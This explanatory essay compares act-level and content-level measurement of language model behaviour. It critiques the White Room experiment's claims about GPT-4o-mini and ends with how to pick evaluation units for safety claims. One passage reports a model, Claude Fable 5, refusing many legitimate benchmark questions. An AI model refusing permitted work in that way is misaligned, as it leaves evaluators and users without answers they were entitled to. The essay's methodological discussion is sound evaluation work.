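# Act-level and content-level measurement of language model behaviour: why the two can disagree and how to choose between them

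## Acts, content and the unit of analysis

Act-level and content-level measurement are two ways of recording how a language model behaves. An evaluator who measures acts records what kind of thing the model did at each point, such as asking, refusing, promising or running a search. An evaluator who measures content records what the output was about or what it claimed. Either record can help answer a question such as whether a model adapts to the person it is talking with, but the two can give opposite answers for the same transcript.

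In an invented exchange, a tenant tells a model that the landlord still has the deposit six weeks after the tenant moved out. The model asks whether the landlord has the tenant's new address. The tenant replies that the landlord has the address and is keeping the deposit because of a stain on the carpet. The model asks whether the stain was there when the tenancy began. The tenant says that it was and that there are photographs. The model asks whether the photographs are dated. Two coders label the model's three replies, one by act and the other by content.

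| Model's reply | Act label | Content label |
|---|---|---|
| First | asks | the tenant's new address |
| Second | asks | age of the stain |
| Third | asks | date of the photographs |

From the act labels alone, a reader would conclude that the model does one thing over and over, and might suspect that it ignores the tenant. The content labels, read beside the tenant's messages, support the opposite view, because in each of its last two questions the model picks up something the tenant has just said. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model had announced that landlords must return deposits within thirty days, then asked whether the tenant knew about the rule, then recommended reading about it. Those would be three different acts on one topic, whatever the tenant wrote in between. Neither case involves a coding error. The same kind of disagreement explains the two verdicts on GPT-4o-mini,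 a small OpenAI model, in an experiment called the White Room.

### Aspect and grain

The phrase "measurement level" covers two choices that an evaluator can make separately. Aspect is what the evaluator records, an act or a content. Grain is how much behaviour each record covers, which may be a claim, a reply, a conversation or a whole task. ("Level" here does not refer to nominal, ordinal and interval scales, which statisticians also call levels of measurement.) The tenant's exchange includes an example of each of the four combinations.

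| | Small grain: one reply | Large grain: the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | The reply asks a question. | The model asked three questions and never gave advice. |
| **Content** | The reply concerns the date of the photographs. | The conversation covered evidence and left out the legal deadline. |

All four entries are true, but an evaluator can't detect the absence of advice or the missing deadline from any single reply. An evaluator who compares act labels for single replies with a content rating for the whole conversation has changed both aspect and grain, so if the labels and the rating disagree, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

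The distinction also applies when models use tools. A tool call is a structured command that a model uses to act on software outside the conversation. It has a type (send an email) and content (the recipient and the text). If a log records only the type, an email apologising to a customer and an email leaking that customer's password look the same.

### Where the split between act and content comes from

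Philosophers of language have long distinguished the content of an utterance from the act it performs. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin argued that many utterances that look like statements do something other than report facts, or something in addition. He called the kind of act an utterance performs its illocutionary force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future". A listener who understands every word may still not know whether the speaker is predicting, commanding or threatening.

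The same content can also be expressed with different forces. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the proposition that the door is shut. A speaker uses the question to ask whether it is true, the command to order someone to make it true, and the statement to assert it. John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, wrote the general form of a speech act as F(p), where F is the force and p the propositional content. Neither determines the other, since the same p can go with many forces and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, knowing that someone has made a promise does not reveal what she promised to do. Because force and content can vary independently, the two columns of labels in the tenant's exchange can disagree.

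L. Jonathan Cohen objected in 1964 that force doesn't need a category of its own, because the meaning of "I promise to read that novel" already guarantees that it is a promise. The usual reply is that a person who says those words while asleep has promised nothing, so the words amount to a promise only in a suitable situation. A coder or a program therefore cannot reliably identify the act from the sentence alone.

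*Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (Reiland) describes Austin's three-way distinction between saying something (a locutionary act), asserting it (illocutionary) and persuading someone by it (perlocutionary). Searle objected to the line between saying and asserting, because Austin meant locutionary acts to have force already and defined all force as illocutionary. Evaluators don't need to settle that dispute. The perlocutionary category is more useful to them, because persuading depends on what happens to the listener. A transcript can show that a model argued for a view and what the view was, but whether the argument changed anyone's mind has to be measured separately, since neither act labels nor content labels record it.

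The evaluator also has to decide what sort of content p is. Many content measures check claims, and a question makes no claim. On one standard analysis, the content of "How many doors are shut?" is the set of its possible answers: none, one, two and so on. In the tenant's exchange, a fact-checker would find nothing in the model's replies to mark true or false, while a coder who labelled topics would have three entries.

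*Towards Mining Effective Pedagogical Strategies from Learner-LLM Educational Dialogues* (He, Mavrikis and Cukurova, 2025) draws a stronger lesson from Searle, that understanding the intention behind an utterance matters more than understanding its content. That priority may be sensible for a study of tutoring, but it does not follow from F(p), in which neither part is more important than the other. It would be the wrong priority for measuring whether a model took in what the tenant wrote.

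Speech act theory may not apply to language models at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties speech acts to speaker meaning, roughly what a speaker is trying to get across, and a model may not be trying to get anything across. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that the dominant theories of language use rest on assumptions about humans that fit predictive systems poorly.

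A definition from engineering avoids much of this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed its standard for labelling dialogue, ISO 24617-2, as current in May 2026. The second edition, *Language resource management* (2020), defines a dialogue act as communicative activity that an interpreter takes to have a communicative function and a semantic content. Semantic content is the objects, events or situations the behaviour is about. Communicative function is how the behaviour changes the "information state" of whoever understands it, meaning their beliefs, expectations, goals and other attitudes.

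The standard's own example is "Do you know what time it is?" An addressee who hears a question comes to believe that the speaker does not know the time and wants to, while one who hears a reproach for lateness comes to believe that the speaker does know it. Because the standard defines an utterance's function by the update it produces in the understander, a coder can label a model's output as a promise if a competent reader would take it as one, without deciding what, if anything, the model intended. *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2017) still describes these updates as changes that the speaker "wants to bring about", but an evaluator can use the labels without assuming that the model wants anything.

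ISO notes that annotators often label the communicative function of a dialogue act but not its semantic content. Its example annotation of a yes-no question records who asked, whom they asked, that the question concerned the task in hand and that it was a yes-no question, but not what was asked. Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues (2020), in *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition*, explain that builders of dialogue systems needed the content too, because a system cannot produce a reply from a function alone. The second edition therefore added an optional module for semantic content. Dialogues labelled without this module form an act-level data set, and their topics cannot be recovered from the labels.

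Acts and content are also not perfectly separate. The standard sorts acts into "dimensions" such as the task itself, feedback, turn-taking and social obligations, and each dimension corresponds to a category of content, so labelling an utterance as feedback already gives a little information about its subject.

### Units of sampling, recording and analysis

The best-developed theory of grain comes from content analysis. *An Overview of Content Analysis* (Stemler, 2001) describes the method as a replicable way of compressing many words into fewer categories by explicit rules. Despite the method's name, these categories can be acts, such as "asks" and "refuses", as well as content, such as "carpet" and "photographs".

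Krippendorff's standard textbook, *Content Analysis* (2004), distinguishes sampling units, recording units (also called coding units) and context units. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives working definitions of all three. A sampling unit, such as a newspaper article or a tweet, is what researchers draw from the population. A recording unit is the segment that a coder places in a category, and it can be no larger than the sampling unit. A context unit is the surrounding material that the coder may consult when choosing the category.

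If a researcher had drawn the tenant's exchange from a thousand such conversations, the conversation would be the sampling unit and each reply a recording unit. The context unit might be everything written up to that point, and its size affects the labels. A coder who sees only the question about whether the photographs are dated can tell that it is a question, but not that it relates to a carpet or responds to anything. In this example, shrinking the context unit harms the content labels more than the act labels.

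A poorly chosen recording unit can spoil the data before anyone labels it. In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Krippendorff (2014) describes radio talk shows cut into 30-second intervals. The intervals are easy to count and look objective, but they may separate a question from its answer and leave two pieces that nobody can interpret. He warns that this adds an unknown amount of uncertainty to the data. Identifying units while reading is also risky, unless someone tests whether a second reader would find the same ones.

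Whole turns are often too big for act labels, though they seem a natural unit for conversation. Bunt and colleagues describe a meeting in which Anne asks Henry to take the group through some slides, and Henry answers, "Ehm... sure, just ordering my notes." In that one turn he takes the floor, stalls for time, accepts the request and explains the delay. ISO 24617-2 therefore applies labels to functional segments, the smallest stretches of behaviour that have a function. However, labellers may agree less on these smaller units, because a change of function is far harder to spot than a change of speaker.

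The unit of analysis is a separate concept. *Sampling*, a chapter in a research methods textbook, defines it as the person, collective or object that a researcher wants to learn about. In a results table, it is whatever counts as one case. An evaluator can label replies but report results per conversation, or label conversations but report results per model.

A single data set can be analysed in several units. In *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded Chinese pupils practising spoken English with a voice chatbot. Their data covered 12 learners, 70 sessions, 4,922 turns and 6,957 acts, since a turn could take two labels. They compared the six learners who had improved most with the six who had improved least. One of the acts they labelled was prompting, in which the chatbot signals an error and leaves the learner to fix it. Prompts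 made up 2.7% of acts in the high-progress sessions and 2.1% in the low-progress ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12 even before correction for multiple comparisons). He and colleagues then counted the sessions that contained particular short sequences of acts, and found that sequences in which a prompt followed a learner's response were more common in high-progress sessions. Both analyses used the same labels, but the first counted individual acts and the second counted sessions containing a sequence.

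Some behaviour exists only across several turns. In their 2025 paper, He and colleagues give the example of scaffolding, where a tutor offers minimal help while the learner works, which is visible only over a series of hints. They also describe how Google's LearnLM team rated tutoring models on both single turns and whole conversations. The team asked whether a single turn inspired interest and, for a whole conversation, which tutor was more like an excellent human tutor. A tutor could do well on every turn and still lose the comparison if it moved to a different interesting topic each time.

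Moving a conclusion from one unit to another is where people go wrong most easily. The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring facts about individuals from figures for groups. Here the "individuals" can be conversations and the "groups" models, as in this invented case with 100 conversations per model:

| | Solved, all conversations | Solved, where the model asked a question | Solved, where it did not |
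|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 100 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

Model B asks questions more often than the other model and solves more problems. Within each model, however, conversations with questions go worse than those without, perhaps because each model asks when the problem is hard. The overall figures for each model are correct, but they do not describe single conversations.

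The same mistake is easy to make with the study of English learners. He and colleagues classed a session as high-progress if its learner improved over the whole ten weeks, and did not measure what any one session taught. High-progress learners asked questions at twice the rate of the others (2.1% of acts against 1.0%). This is evidence about the kind of learner who improved, but much weaker evidence that a session with more questions taught more English.

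### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory turn a column of labels into a number. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a label is. If label x occurs with probability p(x), the entropy of the labels X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With invented figures for a model that either asks or tells:

- It asks half the time: H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit.
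- It asks nine times in ten: H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The entropy of act labels measures act diversity, or how evenly a model's behaviour is spread over the available labels. It is zero when only one label occurs. The tenant's exchange has an entropy of 0 bits on acts and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits on content, but three replies are far too few for an estimate, so these figures only illustrate the calculation. Entropy also depends on the list of labels. If a coder splits "asks" into "asks for a fact" and "asks for confirmation", entropy can rise even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

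High entropy is no sign that a model pays attention to anyone. A model that chose its acts by tossing a coin would get the maximum score for two labels. Mutual information is the better tool for that question, because it measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Let X be the topic a partner raises, money or repairs with equal probability, and Y the topic of the model's reply:

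- The model always takes up the partner's topic: I = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
- The model picks either topic at random, whatever the partner raised: I = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The entropy of the model's topics is 1 bit in both cases, so entropy alone could not tell them apart. One way to measure content responsiveness is the mutual information between what a partner said or did and what the model then says. But a model that always switched to the other topic, answering money with repairs and repairs with money, would also score a full bit. Mutual information shows only that the replies depend on what the partner said or did, so someone still has to read them to find out whether that dependence helps the partner.

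Both quantities depend on the unit of analysis. For example, a model might only ask in five conversations and only tell in five others, all of equal length. The entropy of the act labels across all the replies is then 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, but the average entropy within each conversation is zero. The 1-bit difference is the mutual information between the act label and the conversation. An evaluator who knows which conversation a reply belongs to also knows its act.

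## The White Room experiment: two verdicts on GPT-4o-mini

In 2026 a small research project, AI Ludens, put language models in a simulated town where nothing was at stake and logged what they did. GPT-4o-mini chose to speak on about 96% of its turns, so it looked stuck when judged by its acts. It also had the highest mutual information of the five models, which AI Ludens took as a sign that it adjusted its conversation to every partner. AI Ludens' *The White Room* concludes that acts and content are two layers of behaviour and that an evaluator who looks at only one will misjudge the model. The act-level finding is solid, but the content-level finding depends on which two variables were used to calculate the mutual information, and AI Ludens does not name them in its write-ups.

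### A town with nothing at stake

Jihoon Jeong, a researcher at the Daegu Gyeongbuk Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, started the AI Ludens project to find out whether AI can experience play. He is its only human member. The project's *Research Log* (2026) also lists six AI analysts, all instances of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. In the first experiment, Agora-12, agents (copies of a model acting turn by turn) had to trade to keep up their energy, and many of them kept talking until they died. The White Room experiment used the same town without this danger.

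The town has three locations, the Market, the Plaza and the Alley, and an agent can trade, speak, rest or move. The first phase was a bridge from the earlier experiment and ran for 50 turns with twelve agents, with energy frozen at 100 and no crises. The second phase, which produced the findings about GPT-4o-mini, reduced the town's description to a minimum and ran for 150 turns with ten agents, two from each of five models. Some agents had a persona, a role assigned in their instructions (Observer, Citizen, Merchant or Jester), and others had none. AI Ludens ran everything in both Korean and English. It also changed the prompt from "Choose your action" to "What would you like to do?"

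The two phases together produced 104 runs and 63,923 actions. Those totals don't fit the published design. A full first-phase run would yield 12 × 50 = 600 actions, and a full second-phase run 10 × 150 = 1,500. The second phase needed at least two runs, one in each language, so 104 full runs would yield at least 64,200 actions. Many runs must have been shorter or smaller than designed, or the logs must omit some actions. The discrepancy affects how to judge the result's statistical strength, which depends on how many observations each model contributed.

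AI Ludens also acknowledges that the White Room both removed the threat of death and tripled the number of turns, so a difference from Agora-12 could come from either change or both. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between models within the White Room.

The table shows how often each model spoke without a persona, and its mutual information. The Z-score is how many standard deviations the result is from the average expected for unrelated variables.

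| Model | Speaks, English | Speaks, Korean | Mutual information | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.2% | 96.2% | 0.068 | 33.0 |
| EXAONE | 86.2% | 90.8% | 0.055 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.4% | 85.8% | 0.055 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 23.2% | 0.024 | 7.0 |
| Mistral | 58.9% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 5.5 |

AI Ludens' *Content Play* (2026), a medical-style case report on GPT-4o-mini, reports that the model spoke about 95.7% of the time across all conditions, including those with personas. It calls the model's act diversity "minimal" but ranks it first of five for content, based on the 0.068 and the Z-score of 33. It compares the model to a person who always orders coffee at the same café but has a different conversation with everyone who sits down.

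### The model that kept trading

AI Ludens' *Persistent Delusion Under Feedback* (2026) contrasts GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the role of Merchant, a three-sentence persona telling the agent to value trading. Flash tried to trade in 88–93% of its actions for 150 turns, in a town with no currency and no one to trade with. It kept trying despite receiving 540 failure messages.

AI Ludens describes the 540 failure messages as if one agent received them all, but an agent that acts once a turn, as in Agora-12, can fail at most 150 times in 150 turns. Four agents trading 90% of the time would make exactly 540 attempts, or 135 each, but this split is a guess because AI Ludens doesn't give the number of agents. The model looks unresponsive either way, though 135 failures in a row is less extreme than 540. The messages also carried the label "not_at_market", which suggests that the agents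 were trying to trade in the wrong place, even though moving was one of their four options.

The same model behaved differently as an Observer. It rested about 35% of the time, and resting fell by 11.6 percentage points over the run. AI Ludens measured how far each persona shifted Flash from its usual behaviour using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The Merchant persona scored 0.85 and the Observer persona 0.77. The project had assumed that a persona strong enough to change a model's behaviour would produce something like play. After the Merchant result, the project dropped that assumption, because the largest shift in the data came with no adaptation. This useful result requires only act labels and a log of failures.

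GPT-4o-mini is more repetitive than Flash if we consider only their act labels. A model that trades 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly over the other three actions has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. GPT-4o-mini has about half that if its remaining actions are also split evenly. Calling Flash fixated and GPT-4o-mini sociable therefore requires evidence other than the act labels.

The justification rests partly on the failure messages, but they don't allow a fair comparison, because trading could fail in the White Room and AI Ludens reports no failure message for speaking. GPT-4o-mini may simply have defaulted to one action that always worked. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped speaking after 135 notices that speaking was impossible.

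"Speak" is also a broader label than "trade", which names a fairly specific act. It covers asking, promising, refusing, joking and everything else a person can do with words, so some of GPT-4o-mini's monotony comes from the list of labels and might disappear if a coder split "speak" into narrower labels.

### Play, delusion and the four cells

AI Ludens sorts its cases by act diversity and content responsiveness, which gives four combinations. It has published the scheme twice, with different names.

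| Act diversity | Content responsiveness | Name on the project page | Name in the case report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Pure Delusion (Flash as Merchant) | Fixation (Flash as Merchant) |
| Low | High | Content Play (GPT-4o-mini) | Content Play (GPT-4o-mini) |
| High | Low | Solitary Display (Mistral) | Act Play |
| High | High | Social Play (Flash as Observer) | Full Play |

The project page and the case report have only one name in common. In the third row, they also differ on whether the behaviour counts as play. The project page describes Mistral's pattern as "not quite play", because play requires social feedback. The case report calls varied but unresponsive behaviour "Act Play" and glosses it as "mechanical variety".

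Jeong (2026) writes in *M-CARE*, which introduces the case report format, that its medical terms are "used analogically, not literally" and that the Merchant case does not imply that a model has delusions in the psychiatric sense. "Play" is also a borrowed term. The project's working definition draws on Johan Huizinga's and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's writing about people, and requires an activity to be voluntary, bounded by rules, absorbing and done for its own sake. Neither a share of actions nor a mutual information score can establish that something was done for its own sake. The project counts behaviour as "voluntary" if the prompt did not directly force it, which is an awkward fit for an agent that rests and watches because its instructions made it an Observer.

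The basis for placing each case in its cell matters more than the label, because the "content responsiveness" column mixes different kinds of evidence. For at least two of the four cases, that evidence has nothing to do with what anyone said. AI Ludens reports mutual information for each model as a whole, not for each model in each persona. Flash's overall score, 0.055, ties for second highest, yet Flash as Merchant is in a low-responsiveness cell because it ignored failure messages from the environment. Flash as Observer counts as highly responsive because it rested less as the run went on, which is a change in acts over time and could have happened with no one else present. Mistral's high act diversity holds in English, but in Korean it spoke 84.9% of the time, about as often as Flash.

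For GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, the evidence is the mutual information.

### Which variables?

Mutual information relates two variables, so a score can be interpreted only when both are specified. AI Ludens introduces its score with the question "does what your neighbor does change what you do?" Read literally, the question relates two acts, so X would be the neighbour's action (trade, speak, rest or move) and Y the model's own next action.

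A few paragraphs later, the score is instead presented as evidence that GPT-4o-mini "adjusts what it says to who it's talking to". The score would support that only if Y were some feature of the model's words, such as their topic, and X were the partner's identity or words. Neither the project page nor the case report defines X or Y. AI Ludens' *Commons* lists the "Mutual Information analysis" among the White Room materials it describes as open, so the code should show the definitions, but a reader cannot check them from the published findings.

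The project page strongly suggests that the variables were acts. In one of its two interpretations, a Claude instance named Luca asks whether play can exist entirely within the content of speech. Luca answers that current tools can't settle the matter and that researchers would need a different analysis, covering the agents' words as well as their actions. That analysis would already have existed if the mutual information had come from the text of the conversations.

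AI Ludens therefore most likely compared acts with acts and labelled the result as content. If so, both verdicts on GPT-4o-mini are act-level. The first describes how its acts were distributed, and the second describes how they depended on other agents' acts. A model can easily be repetitive by the first measure and responsive by the second without any difference between acts and content.

### How much acts alone could explain

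One objection to this reading is that if GPT-4o-mini almost always speaks, its acts may vary too little to be predicted from a neighbour's behaviour. A score of 0.068 would then have to come from the words.

A known limit makes it possible to check. Mutual information can't be larger than the entropy of either variable, because knowing one thing can't remove more uncertainty about another than there was to begin with. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) gives the limit for an agent's actions A and messages M as

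0 ≤ I(A;M) ≤ min{H(A), H(M)}

The same limit applies to a neighbour's acts and the model's acts. GPT-4o-mini spoke 95.7% of the time, leaving 4.3% for the other three actions. If they shared it evenly, each occurred 1.43% of the time, and the entropy of the model's acts was:

- speak: 0.957 × log₂(1/0.957) ≈ 0.061 bits
- trade, rest and move together: 3 × 0.0143 × log₂(1/0.0143) ≈ 0.263 bits
- total: about 0.32 bits

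An uneven split lowers the ceiling, but not by much. If the model rested on every turn when it didn't speak, the entropy would be about 0.26 bits, the minimum for a model that speaks 95.7% of the time. The reported score is about a fifth of the even-split figure and just over a quarter of this minimum. AI Ludens gives no unit for the score, but if it is in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), it equals 0.098 bits, which is still below both figures.

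An invented set of 1,000 turns, in which the neighbour and the model only speak or rest, shows what such a score could look like.

| | Model then speaks | Model then rests |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour spoke (900 turns) | 887 | 13 |
| Neighbour rested (100 turns) | 70 | 30 |

The model speaks on 957 turns (95.7%). It rests 30% of the time after a neighbour has rested and 1.4% of the time after a neighbour has spoken. The mutual information is about 0.070 bits, close to the reported figure. The table does not depend on what the model said, so it would be the same if the model had repeated one greeting on all 957 turns.

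The objection therefore fails, although the calculation only shows that acts *could* account for the score. It leaves open whether they did.

The ceiling also counts in AI Ludens' favour in one respect. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* uses the limit to put mutual information on a common scale, and something similar is possible here. Mistral spoke 58.9% of the time in English, so its acts could have had up to about 1.63 bits of entropy, and its score of 0.013 is roughly 1% of that. GPT-4o-mini's maximum was far lower, and its score is about 21% of it. These percentages are rough because they compare a score for all conditions with an act distribution that is partly assumed. Still, if the scores do come from acts, GPT-4o-mini's rare departures from speaking tracked something about its neighbours much more closely than Mistral's frequent ones did, which would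 be an interesting finding about acts.

### What a Z-score of 33 adds

The case report relies on both the mutual information and a Z-score of 33. A Z-score grows with both the amount of data and the size of the effect, so a high value does not by itself show that the effect is large.

Suppose an evaluator has N independent pairs of labels, each pair consisting of a neighbour's act and the model's next act. If the two are unrelated, then 2N times the mutual information in nats follows, roughly, a chi-square distribution. With four possible acts on each side the distribution has (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9 degrees of freedom, which gives it a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 4.24. A score of 0.068 bits is 0.047 nats. The numbers of pairs below are invented:

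| Pairs (N) | 2N × mutual information | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 24 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 377 | 87 |

The model is equally responsive in every row. All that changes is how sure the evaluator can be that its responsiveness isn't zero.

AI Ludens' own results show the same separation. EXAONE and Flash have the same mutual information, 0.055, but their Z-scores are 26.5 and 17.3 respectively. Under the formula above, this would happen if Flash contributed about two-thirds as many pairs as EXAONE. Other explanations are possible, because AI Ludens reports neither the number of pairs nor how the Z-scores were calculated. Either way, the gap in Z-scores is no reason to think that EXAONE listened more.

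The formula also assumes independent pairs, but consecutive turns in a conversation aren't independent. An agent that has spoken fifty times in a row will probably speak again, so its fifty turns hold less information than fifty turns from fifty separate runs. A test that treats those turns as independent will produce a Z-score that is too high.

Small samples also distort the mutual information, because chance alone makes it slightly positive even when two variables are unrelated. With four acts on each side and N pairs, the average for unrelated variables is about 9/(2N) nats. For 500 pairs that is 0.013 bits, the same as Mistral's score. Mistral's Z-score of 5.5 suggests that its dependence was real, but without knowing N, it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.013 is noise, or whether GPT-4o-mini was really five times as responsive, as reported on the project page.

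### Dependence without response

Even if the dependence is real and large, it may not be a response to anyone. A shared cause could produce it, just as rain usually explains why two people open their umbrellas at the same moment.

In an invented run of 150 turns, every agent moves around the town for the first six turns and speaks for the remaining 144. Each agent's act is then perfectly predictable from its neighbour's act on the same turn. The mutual information is about 0.24 bits, more than three times GPT-4o-mini's score, and each agent speaks 96% of the time. Yet no agent has reacted to any other, because they all followed the same schedule.

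Location could have the same effect if, for example, agents in the Market tend to trade and agents in the Plaza tend to talk. Language could too, when an evaluator pools English and Korean runs. AI Ludens' *Language-Dependent Identity Split* (2026) reports that Llama spoke 86% of the time in English and 23% in Korean. If a second model also spoke less in Korean, the two models' speech would be correlated in the pooled data even if they never met. This explanation doesn't work for GPT-4o-mini, because its speaking rate is nearly the same in the two languages (95.2% and 96.2%). Pairing it with Llama over equal numbers of English and Korean turns would create only about 0.0002 bits of dependence between whether one model speaks and whether the other does. Time and location remain possible explanations.

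The project has met this sort of problem before. AI Ludens' *Agora-12* reports that 49.5% of agents that started in the Market survived, against 6.9% of those that started in the Plaza. Starting location had the largest effect in the data, but the analysts had treated it as background while they studied personas. The project also nearly announced that language determined whether agents survived, then found that the English prompts contained more survival advice than the Korean ones. To its credit, it published both mistakes. After these mistakes, it is hard to assume that shared circumstances had no effect in a town with the same three locations.

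Research on communication between artificial agents has terms for the missing step. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages correlate with what it observes or intends to do, from *positive listening*, where an agent updates its beliefs or acts differently because of a message it received. The formal test for listening compares how an agent acts when it receives the message with how it acts when a blank replaces the message and everything else stays the same. If the behaviour is the same, the agent wasn't listening. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes an earlier measure that used the mutual information between one agent's messages and another's actions. According to the survey, Lowe and colleagues showed that only a high causal influence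 of the message is both necessary and sufficient for listening.

AI Ludens heads its table of scores "Who Listens?", but by that standard the table can't show which models listen, because it reports a correlation and no intervention. The project's internal critic, a Gemini instance named Cas, makes nearly the same point on the same page: the models might be "parallel performers whose outputs happen to correlate". To test for listening, an evaluator could replay a turn with the neighbour's message removed or, more easily, check whether replies fit their real partners better than shuffled ones.

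### The evidence from personas

AI Ludens reports other evidence that GPT-4o-mini's words varied while its acts did not. The model talked about observing as an Observer and about value and exchange as a Merchant, but it spoke roughly 95% of the time in both roles. The case report calls this pattern *Act-Content Dissociation*, meaning that a persona changes what the model says but not what it does. It describes the pattern as a measurement problem and "NOT a pathology".

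This is quite believable, since a chat model told that it is a merchant will very probably talk about trade, and a log that records only "speak" would not show it. But the case report gives no figures for the change, such as the share of utterances about exchange with and without the persona, and no sample of the conversations. The project did count topics for another model, Mistral, which talked about governance in 16.8% of its utterances without a persona and in 15.7% as a Merchant, a difference that Jeong calls small. A similar count for GPT-4o-mini would have measured the dissociation.

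Even with figures, the persona evidence would not show that GPT-4o-mini had "a genuinely different conversation" with each partner. A persona comes from the experimenter's instructions, so a model could adopt it completely while ignoring everyone in the room. A merchant, for example, could talk at length about value and exchange while giving every passer-by the same sales pitch. The persona evidence does make it more likely that act-level and content-level measurements can disagree.

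### How strong the evidence is

Jeong grades the evidence in the M-CARE paper on a scale from level 1 (anecdote or self-report) to level 4 (a controlled experiment that a different research group has replicated). The White Room cases are at level 2, structured observation with partial controls, and Jeong cites the experiment as an example of a study that changed several variables at once. AI Ludens' *Clinical Case Reports (M-CARE)* (2026), the online index of cases, lists them under "Controlled Experiments", which could lead readers to overrate the evidence. Of the paper's 20 cases, one reaches level 3 and none reaches level 4. All 20 come from a single research group, and Jeong calls independent replication essential.

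In *Model Medicine*, the paper that set out the wider research programme, Jeong (2026) had already reclassified the data from the earlier experiment, Agora-12, as "case report-level reference material", which can suggest hypotheses but cannot validate the tools built on the data. He also withdrew his diagnosis of Mistral's extreme behaviour in Agora-12 as a disorder, and called it a trait that showed itself under stress. In *MTI*, which introduces a test of model temperament, Jeong (2026) repeats the correction, calling the first clinical interpretation of such extremes "premature" and treating them as ordinary variation between models.

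The temperament test comes closer to measuring content than the White Room did. It gives a model the same task under different conditions and scores the change in its keywords separately from the change in the length of its answers. Across nine instruction-tuned models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57, so a large change in keywords did not always come with a large change in length. But the test covered small models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters in prepared scenarios, and did not examine what GPT-4o-mini said to its neighbours in the White Room.

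## Choosing the unit from the claim

AI Ludens calculated a mutual information score first and then used it to support a claim about conversations, which the score may not have measured. An evaluator can avoid this problem by first writing down the claim that the evaluation is supposed to support, then asking where the harm or benefit in that claim would occur and making that the unit.

The claim "The model will not give a stranger working instructions for a weapon" is specific enough to determine the unit of measurement, whereas "The model is safe" is too vague. The harm would occur when the stranger receives usable instructions, so the evaluator should record whether the output contains them, regardless of whether the model also apologised or added a warning. The unit should be just large enough to contain the whole harm. A single answer is enough if it could hold all the instructions,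 but if a user could collect them piece by piece over ten answers, the unit has to be the conversation.

| Claim | Where the harm or benefit occurs | Aspect | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses harmful requests | In the decision to decline | Act | One reply |
| It gives no dangerous help | In the information the user ends up with | Content | One reply, or the conversation if help can add up |
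| It doesn't turn away legitimate users | In the declined request | Act | One reply |
| It serves all groups equally | In the difference between groups | Both | All replies to one group, set against all replies to another |
| It doesn't abuse anyone | In what the reply does with abusive words | Both | One reply, read with the message it answers |
| It is even-handed | In the impression a reader takes from the answer | Content | Whole answers on matched questions |
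| It leans left when it has to choose | In the option it selects | Content | One choice |
| It deletes nothing without permission | In the deletion | Act | One tool call, read with the permissions given |

The same logs can support different claims. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused many benchmark questions that companies used to test it, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers in its scores. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The scores with substitutes describe what a customer gets from the service, and the scores without them describe what Fable 5 itself delivers. Neither set measures how well Fable 5 could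 answer the questions it refused, which someone worried about its knowledge of biology would want to know.

### Refusals and harmful answers

The first two claims in the table are easy to confuse, and evaluators often use refusals as evidence that a model gives no dangerous help. In this invented case, two models each receive the same 100 harmful requests:

| | Refuses | Answers, but unusably | Gives usable harmful help |
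|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Model B | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Model B refuses 60 times and model A refuses 40 times, but B also gives harmful help more often, 40 times to A's 30. A claim that a model gives no harmful help is about content, so A does better on it despite refusing less.

The refusals still matter because model A's 30 unusable answers might come from ignorance rather than caution. If they do, a more knowledgeable successor that refused the same 40 requests could give harmful help on the other 60. Someone deciding whether to release model A today should rely on the content figure. But model A's refusal rate is a better guide to how a stronger model with the same safety training would behave, and anyone deciding whether to reuse that training also needs to know why the 30 answers were unusable.

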